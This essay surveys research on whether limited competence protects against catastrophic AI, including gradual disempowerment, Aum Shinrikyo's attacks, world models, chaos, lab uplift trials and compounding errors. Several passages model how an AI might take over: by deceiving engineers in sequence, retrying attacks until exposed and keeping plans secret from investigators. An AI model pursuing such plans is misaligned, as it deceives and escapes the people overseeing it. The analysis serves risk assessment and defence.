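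Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument closer to the first story. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for work has long made up around 60%. Companies make things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

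Governments similarly need people to pay taxes, obey military orders and carry out policies, which gives those people some power to refuse. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. Cultures also depend on people, since an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually have nobody left to spread it. This dependence has never guaranteed good treatment, as slavery and genocide show, but it has limited how far a society can function without its people.

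If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, these limits would weaken. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can fund itself without taxing its population and can buy the loyalty of the people whose support it needs.

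They distinguish two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses can pay more for land and energy. The second could plausibly end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI eliminates jobs until people can't afford to survive. It classes the risk as unintentional and the competence as "variable".

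### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice this happening and still fail to stop it, because the companies replacing people would grow richer and could spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion. They point to the tobacco industry, which shaped both policy and attitudes for decades. Such influence can be overcome, since many countries eventually restricted smoking and far fewer of their people now smoke. But the governments that acted against tobacco still depended on their citizens, and that dependence is disappearing in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe.

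Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to keep another in check would shift the problem from one to the other. If people lost their jobs, for instance, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But the government would then no longer need its citizens' taxes, while they would need its money, so they would depend more on its goodwill just as it had less reason to show any.

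The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. A government's need for its citizens' money therefore can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive, and strong institutions may survive long after the conditions that produced them have changed. But Norway still needs its people to work and to serve in the army, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a country that didn't.

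*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Progress relies on investment, chip factories and reasonably stable governments. If people who lost their livelihoods rioted or stopped spending, disempowerment might interrupt the AI progress that drives it. That would slow the loss of control, though the society might face other disasters.

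Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that if every AI did what its user wanted, people could ask their AIs to warn them that they were losing power and to suggest what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designer's intentions is not enough, because a person or company that gave up an advantage would lose out to one that kept it. Good advice doesn't automatically solve cooperation problems like this. But people have solved some of them by treaty, and AI might make it easier to check whether everyone is keeping to an agreement. Obedient AI is therefore no guarantee against disempowerment, though it doesn't follow that disempowerment is likely once AI is obedient.

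Delegating work to AIs might be much harder to reverse than to prevent. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from changing course. He expected almost everyone "doing anything in the world" to oppose going back, because almost all of them would be AIs.

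This route could end in takeover even if no AI ever set out to achieve it. A sudden failure of many automated systems along the way could also kill large numbers of people. If it ended in extinction, the machines would have to run without human maintainers, but here companies would build the necessary robots for profit, over decades and in the open. (RAND's claim that extinction could not be accidental covers weapons and heat-trapping gases, so it doesn't settle this case.)

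None of this would happen unless AI systems could do ordinary work well, for long periods, in a great many jobs. A business that replaced its staff with agents that lost orders and forgot appointments would soon want its staff back. A lack of competence may therefore protect people better here than it does against a hacker, who needs an agent to succeed only occasionally. Commercial pressure may weaken this protection, though. Buyers judge an AI by what they can measure, so they may keep using one that improves the quarterly figures while doing hidden damage.

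### When a clumsy attempt still kills

People have attempted mass murder with ambitious plans and poor execution. The best-known example is probably the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, a lot of money and members with university training in chemistry and biology. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. In 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all lost. The group then put much of its effort into weapons.

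Between 1990 and 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to use biological weapons, including botulinum toxin and anthrax. As far as anyone knows, these biological attacks killed nobody. The anthrax they released over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

They did better with sarin, a nerve agent, but still fell far short of their aims. They built a factory to produce about 70 tonnes of it but never got the factory working properly. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch and attacked the Tokyo subway. That attack killed 14 people, including one who died later, and sent more than 5,000 to hospital.

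Aum had intent, money and scientists but still lacked competence. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could easily turn dangerous knowledge into a weapon. How much of the difficulty lies in laboratory know-how, and whether a model can pass it on, are separate questions. But after failing with one weapon, the group tried another, and a rushed attack with a poor product still killed people. An AI that would probably bungle an attack could therefore still hurt people.

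The case also helps with a puzzle about repeated attempts. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

By this formula, an attacker with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. But the formula can mislead when attempts are not independent. Aum's biological attacks were not independent, because the same people made each attempt with the same gaps in their knowledge, much as copies of one AI model can share a blind spot. Aum had more success after it switched to a different kind of weapon, which suggests that an attacker with several unrelated methods is more dangerous than one who repeats the same method.

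We can learn only so much about an AI from a human cult. Aum had land, laboratories and followers who could carry things onto a train, whereas an AI would need to recruit people or control machines. Its leader's whims also shaped its work, and its scientists had to learn much of it as they went. An AI might know far more than they did and could retry a failed computer attack in seconds, but it could not speed up retrying a failed laboratory experiment by nearly as much. Aum is also a single case that became famous because it killed people, so we can infer little from it about how often such groups give up or get caught before anyone hears of them.

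A clumsy attempt at takeover looks hopeless. Police raided Aum's compound two days after the subway attack and arrested its leaders over the following months, and within weeks parliament had passed a law against sarin. An attacker who has to hold on to power afterwards cannot succeed if a failed attack provokes that kind of response. A mass-casualty catastrophe is more plausible, but the attacker would need enough skill to start something that kept growing without further help, as an epidemic does. A clumsy attacker would also lack the persistence to kill every survivor.

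How much skill an AI would need to cause a catastrophe also depends on the defenders. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 essay, Ihor Kendiukhov argues that people worried about artificial superintelligence (ASI) have paid too little attention to disasters in which the AI is not especially competent. Such an AI could still cause a disaster, he argues, because humanity's response might be extremely incompetent too. He cites a bug at OpenAI that reversed the reward signal during training. Human raters had been giving very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write as explicitly as it could. The team was asleep at the time and found out only after training had finished. Nobody died from that mistake, but defenders have missed more serious warnings. Japanese investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound by late 1994,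 months before the attack in Tokyo.

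## Does a dangerous AI need an accurate model of the world?

Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack could not have killed anyone, however well organised it was, because the strain was harmless. Plans fail when the planner is wrong about what a step will do. An AI with an inaccurate model of the world would keep making such mistakes, which might protect people from it. But a plan may not require as accurate a model as it seems to, and AI systems may understand the world better than their mistakes suggest.

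### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how its environment behaves. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state the agent chooses between two or more actions, and each action has a fixed probability $p$ of leading to any particular next state. A world model here is a set of estimates $\hat{p}$ of these probabilities.

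A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a series. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If $n$ is greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine a world model whose errors satisfy

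$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, an observer extracts this model by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its choices. For example, suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can bet that the door will open more than 30 times in 100 pulls, or that it will open 30 times or fewer. If the agent bets well, its choice shows which outcome it has learned to expect. The observer can estimate how often the lever works by changing the number 30 and noting where the agent switches its bet.

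Suppose an action has an even chance of working, and an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. Under the formula, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points. For an agent that did only a tenth as well as the best, the same guarantee would require goals with up to 901 sub-goals. So even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if it sometimes completes very long plans of many kinds.

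The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the first agent's estimate could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still do well overall. Such events, like a technician reading a log that nobody usually opens, might matter a great deal to someone trying to keep a plot secret.

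The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. It has to know which button to press, but not how often the button works. This fits the case of a hacker who directs an AI one step at a time, since the hacker can work out where the steps lead.

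The researchers tested their method in a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. With more experience, the agents managed longer goals, and the world models extracted from their choices became more accurate. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

The real world violates the theorem's other assumptions. It has too many states for a short list, and nobody sees all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are random or that the agent sees only in part. The assumption that probabilities never change may be the hardest to defend for a plan against people, who would behave differently once they discovered the plan. The theorem does not establish that an agent uses its world model to plan, or that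 any current system meets the theorem's conditions. It applies only to agents that succeed at many kinds of goal, so an AI that had learned one harmful routine might know little else.

The result gives sceptics some support. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent has to learn while acting, and it can learn only as fast as the world responds to its actions.

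But the theorem also weakens the bullseye argument that developers would leave an AI with flaws that hinder a takeover. The proof assumes only that an AI succeeds at a small set of simple goals, and the AI could in principle use the knowledge behind that success to pursue any other goal in the same environment. A company that trained an AI to run long and varied projects would teach it about suppliers, passwords and people, regardless of how the company wanted it to use that knowledge.

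### Good maps and bad navigation

Experiments with smaller models seemed to show that a system could predict well while understanding very little. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on taxi rides through Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, a model had to predict the next turn. The most accurate one chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map bore little resemblance to Manhattan. The model also did much worse when they repeatedly forced it off course.

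In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), the same group trained a model on 10 million sequences of orbital motion, and it accurately predicted where the planets would go next. When they trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. Kepler could similarly describe the planets' paths without knowing Newton's law, but Newton's law also covers tides and cannonballs. A model that has learned only the planets' paths can't solve those other problems.

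An AI like this would be bad at conquest, because a plan against humanity would soon lead it into situations nobody had recorded. However, later work on the taxi model found a different explanation for its failures. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's internals and found a faithful map of Manhattan. They could read off exactly which turns were legal at 99.4% of the 4,516 intersections. They also changed the model's internal record of the taxi's position, placing the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model at least once made the move that would have been right from the new position.

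The taxi went wrong because the model lost track of where it was on this map. The model stores thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. On a long trip, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The model then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Training rides started nine moves from their goal, but test rides typically started 32 moves away. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides, and on about a quarter of rides when the researchers kept forcing detours.

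Most of these mix-ups did no harm, because the model stores intersections with the same legal turns close together. The model could also use its record of recent positions to recover its location. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the interference, illegal moves became much less likely. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already found that networks with more layers did much better at the taxi task. It also used shorter test trips, so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for errors in the map.

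We therefore can't infer from an AI's blunders that it lacks the knowledge to avoid them. This makes incompetence a less dependable protection, since a modest improvement might let a system use knowledge it already has. However, knowledge alone is not enough, since the taxi model had an excellent map and still got lost. Beckmann and colleagues studied only one small model of one city, and the finding about gravity still stands. But the orbital model was trained only on orbits, while current leading models are trained on physics textbooks and can use a computer to do the calculations.

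### How far ahead anyone can see

Even a perfect understanding of how the world works would not let an AI predict everything. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. Heninger (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks.

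Better measurement helps surprisingly little. Suppose a forecast starts with an error $e_0$ that doubles at every step, and becomes useless when the error reaches $E$. The number of useful steps is

$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right).$$

If someone makes the first measurement a thousand times more precise, $k$ rises by $\log_2 1000$, or about ten. So if the error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the prediction by about ten days. In Heninger's pinball machine, where the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the same improvement extends it by only about four bounces.

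Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would have "ample headroom" above humans at almost everything. Chaos limits performance on some skills that depend on prediction, and no amount of intelligence can raise that limit. According to AI Impacts, a superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over people if they were already close to the limit on many important skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI systems, but people would be in serious trouble if they were far below it.

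In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman apply this reasoning to strategy. They doubt that an AI would win by playing "3-dimensional chess" against humanity. Longer-term plans depend more on events that nobody can foresee, so a brilliant planner has less of an advantage over an ordinary one. AI has its clearest advantage in short tasks with quick results, such as writing code. People could use AI systems for those tasks and keep the long-term decisions for themselves.

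This is a good argument against the idea of an AI that wins by foreseeing everything. It is less convincing against Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs of roughly human skill win through their numbers. Those AIs could be as bad as people at predicting the next decade and still get more work done than people. The argument also assumes that people keep control of the systems that do the short tasks, which is part of the dispute.

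### Feedback instead of foresight

A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims again, rather than working out where it will be after 12 bounces. A reader responding to *You can’t predict a game of pinball* argued that the more an intelligent agent can control what happens, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* likewise argues that an AI could outsmart people even though nobody can forecast the weather far ahead. After all, people have won wars without knowing what the weather would be a month later.

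Feedback can also limit errors that keep doubling. If a forecast of an object's position starts one metre off and the error doubles every minute, the forecast is off by more than 1,000 kilometres after 20 minutes. But if someone can measure the position to within a metre every five minutes, the error never exceeds 32 metres. A planner that gets regular measurements and can act on them therefore doesn't need better foresight.

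A planner can also avoid relying on what it can't predict. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that people using an AI that only answers questions would ask it for plans that don't depend on unpredictable things, rather than asking it to predict them. An AI seeking power might plan the same way, keeping several routes open and preparing a fallback for each.

Feedback only helps, though, if the AI can wait for the results of each step, observe them, and still change its plan. It can't retry a step that exposes it. Fallback plans need their own money, equipment and helpers, and each plan adds evidence for investigators to find.

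Limited computing power tends to create the same problems for a planner. In principle, quantum physics gives exact equations for the behaviour of any material or molecule. But describing just 28 electrons exactly, with only ten grid points in each direction, would take about $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. By one rough estimate, a quick method would take 16 hours on a small supercomputer to analyse a material with 1,000 electrons, and it can get a basic electrical property wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method would take about two years and could still be off by around 10%.

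A plan that involved designing a new technology would rely on many such approximations, each building on others. An AI could find better ones. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts the shapes of many proteins by learning from known examples, without solving the exact equations. But a shape is much easier to predict than everything a molecule will do inside a living body, and nobody knows how good the approximations can get. Where they fall short, the AI would have to run experiments, which take time and might arouse suspicion. This is a serious obstacle to a plan that needs an untested invention to work in secret on the first try, but much less of one to a plan that uses existing weapons or ordinary hacking.

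### Knowledge and know-how

An AI could also know exactly what has to happen in a laboratory but be unable to get it done. Scientists use the term *tacit knowledge* for skills and intuitions that are hard to write down, such as a steady hand or a feeling that an experiment is going wrong. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the term covers very different abilities. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, and large numbers of students do. It can take years to learn how to work out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented. The article therefore treats a lack of basic skill as a weak barrier to misuse and a lack of expert judgment as a real one.

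METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial to find out, which they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

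The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 76 participants access to the internet but not to AI. They gave the other 77 access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off.

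Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through each task. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

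This surprised experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during set hours, and many may not have known how to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. METR warns that trials like this might underestimate what AI can do in the real world,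 because users improve with practice and other companies build tools around the models.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without it. A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests it is only partly true that AI supplied the knowledge and that poor manual skill was the remaining barrier.

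Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which SecureBio published with researchers from RAND in November 2026. They looked closely at one task that began with choosing the right materials and method, which someone could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the hands-on work look very difficult. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them, and only 29 had made choices that could have worked. So up to 41% of the people with a workable approach succeeded, though this group may also have been more able than the other participants.

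The models in the 2025 trial often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. The researchers expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence of what a beginner could do with AI now.

AI still seems less useful in the laboratory than elsewhere. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, September 2026) covered a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) tested whether agents could make laboratory decisions themselves. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what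 to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues gave them one-sentence hints, the agents showed that they had the relevant knowledge, much as the taxi model had its map. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, since it depends on one laboratory's decisions and another good scientist might have chosen differently.

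An AI acting on its own could try to hire experts or use automated laboratories instead of teaching a beginner. This would make up for its lack of hands and much of its lack of manual skill. But Aum also had trained scientists, and they failed with biological weapons. An AI in charge of such a team would have to decide what to try after each failure, and the agents in LabBench usually got that kind of decision wrong.

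## How do small errors add up over a long plan?

A brilliant agent could still fail at a long plan because of ordinary mistakes. Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and a single failure ruins the plan, so the chance of completing it is $p^n$. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 23,000 attempts. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models, which write their answers one piece at a time, were doomed.

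People who worry about AI can use the same arithmetic. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how long a plan can be if an agent is to complete it with a chosen probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Once an agent rarely makes mistakes, a small further improvement lengthens its plans enormously.

| Success per step | Plan length with an even chance of success | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
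|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% | 90% |

An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% success on single steps could complete plans ten times as long, even though progress might seem to have nearly stopped on a test of single steps.

It also matters whether the agent can repair its mistakes. If it catches and fixes a share $r$ of them before they do any damage, its chance of completing the plan becomes

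$$\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 95% of its errors would complete a 1,000-step plan about 61% of the time. It would make about ten errors, but only one step in 2,000 would leave an error unrepaired. An agent that couldn't repair its errors would need to get 99.95% of its steps right to do as well.

But an agent can only repair a mistake it notices. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, cites evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. A programmer's tests supply that information within seconds. An AI that tried to recruit a helper might hear nothing for weeks, and if the helper had gone to the police, it might never find out which message had been the mistake. An agent may therefore repair a much larger share of its errors in software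 work than it would in a conspiracy.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formulas assume that an agent is as accurate on its thousandth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

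Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment, which had 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. When the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding them as separate tasks, the models did both almost perfectly. They struggled mainly with keeping track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

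The models also became less accurate from turn to turn, partly because they had more and more text to process. To test whether the models' own mistakes contributed too, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include wrong answers at different rates. The more errors the record contained, the more often a model got the hundredth turn wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the record was error-free, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

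Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, seemed to have overcome the problem. The ones Sinha and colleagues tested were just as accurate on the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also handle far more steps at once. When given many words in a single turn, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in every 10,000 steps. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432 numbers. Both models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

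Real agents may still suffer from a version of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three tests that were more realistic, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it. In one, an agent trying to shop online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Classifying the failures takes judgement, because an agent can also repeat itself when it has no better idea.

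The most obvious remedies have drawbacks. When the researchers told models to check their earlier work, some ran out of space for text sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the record worked better, but only because the task required nothing except the latest total. An AI deceiving several people would have to remember what it had told each of them.

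### Ord's half-life

Real work seldom divides into equal steps, so it can be easier to measure a task by how long it would take a person. In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ would then be

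$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the length of task that it completes half the time. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, which is why Ord calls $h$ a half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

By the same formula, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about $0.32h$, and 99% of the time on tasks of about $h/69$. An agent with an even chance of completing a ten-hour task would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than nine minutes.

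Ord compared the model with METR's measurements of how long a software task agents can complete. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% chance of completing 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance of completing 15-minute tasks. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is about 0.25. The model predicts 0.32, but the difference is within the margin of error. The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so a constant failure rate would give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the figures combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

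In February 2026, after a new analysis of the data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that he had probably been wrong about the constant failure rate. The analysis added a number $k$ that lets the risk change during a task:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the original formula. If $k$ is less than 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. The estimates were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

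The revised formula makes long plans look considerably more feasible. For a task eight times as long as $h$, the original formula gives a 0.4% chance of success, and the revised one gives about 9%. People would have about a 22% chance on a task eight times as long as their own $h$. But the revision makes agents look worse at short tasks. With $k$ at 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-hour task would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute.

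Neither end of the curve is well established. METR uses a different formula, which fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord considers these horizons deeply uncertain because the data don't show which formula is right.

The falling risk may mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task. But it could also arise because some tasks are harder than others. Agents would tend to fail the hard ones early, so the attempts still going would mostly be at easy ones. The average risk would then fall even if the risk within each task stayed constant, and an AI in the middle of one very difficult plan would not benefit.

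Ord notes that $k$ has changed little as models have improved. Newer models have been less likely to fail at each point in a task, so they can complete longer tasks, but their pattern of failure has not become more like that of people.

### What happened in 23,392 attempts

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing to study how success declines as tasks get longer. Each model tried each task three times with each of two kinds of scaffolding, for a total of 23,392 completed attempts. With the simpler scaffolding, the models succeeded on average 76% of the time on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of up to half an hour, and about 51% on tasks of up to two hours. The average was 52% on even longer tasks, so success did not decline further.

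The researchers nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than steady compounding would predict, because an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to stick to it. They support this with calculations for two of the weaker models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of the shortest tasks. If tasks of up to two hours were like four short tasks in a row, it should have completed about 33% of them, but it completed only 22%. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, a stronger model, which completed 85%. The longer tasks were in fact at least six times as long as the short ones, so DeepSeek V3 beat the prediction by more than these figures suggest. These results therefore don't show that errors compound quickly in strong agents, though they may in weak ones.

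The type of work mattered more than its length. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the models' scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing they fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An agent may need only four to eight actions to process documents that would take a person an hour, but it needs 15 to 25 for software work of the same length. So the time a person needs is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. A plan that would take people years might include long stretches of work that an AI could finish in a few actions, and short conversations that it could easily ruin.

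Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in which an agent stops behaving coherently. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%. The researchers think stronger models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them. However, they detect meltdowns from the variety of tools an agent uses within a few actions, and their threshold requires at least four different tools. An agent could use that many while working sensibly, and one that kept repeating the same useless search would not count. The finding is therefore weak evidence that better agents are more likely to stop behaving coherently.

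In the second kind of scaffolding, the agents had a notepad for important facts. It helped none of the ten models on the longer tasks, and six did worse with it. The extra notes took up actions and space that the agents needed for the work. A better-designed memory might help, and Chen and colleagues observe that the same model can complete longer tasks in better software.

Khanal and colleagues didn't test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the agents they did test faced neither opponents nor lasting consequences. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks, which is a reason to distrust anyone who uses a simple formula to argue that a takeover is impossible or only a few years away.

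### Retrying and getting caught

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, but only an 8% chance ($0.6^5$) of succeeding all five times. An attacker who can keep looking for a way into a network needs only one success, while an AI with a secret plan might need to deceive five engineers in a row.

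As with Aum's biological attacks, real attempts are rarely independent. Khanal and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of customer-service tasks when it tried each once. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of the tasks. It did so on 25%, presumably because some tasks were easy for it and others were beyond it. Multiplying average success rates can therefore understate an agent's reliability on tasks it does well.

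Many plans fall between these extremes, because an attacker can retry until a failure gives it away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure ends the whole effort with probability $d$, perhaps because someone notices and shuts the AI down. If the AI fails unnoticed, it tries again. Adding up its chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

$$p + p(1-p)(1-d) + p(1-p)^2(1-d)^2 + \cdots = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}.$$

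An AI with a 5% chance of success per attempt that kept trying until it succeeded or was exposed would succeed 51% of the time if 5% of its failures exposed it. If half of its failures exposed it, it would succeed 10% of the time. An incompetent attacker can therefore be quite dangerous unless somebody is watching for failed attempts.

The same calculation shows why long plans depend heavily on secrecy. If a plan had five stages like this, and 5% of failures exposed the AI, it would get through all five about 4% of the time. If only 1% of failures exposed it, its chance would rise to 42%, even though it was no better at any of the tasks. Defenders may not be able to make an AI worse at hacking, but they can lower its chance of success by investigating failed logins and strange requests that did no damage.

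The formula leaves out several things that could help either side. It assumes that the AI has unlimited time, learns nothing from its failures, and is never exposed by its successes. But stealing a large sum of money would probably attract more attention than failing to steal it. Defenders might also fix the weakness the AI was trying to exploit without realising that an AI was behind the attempts.

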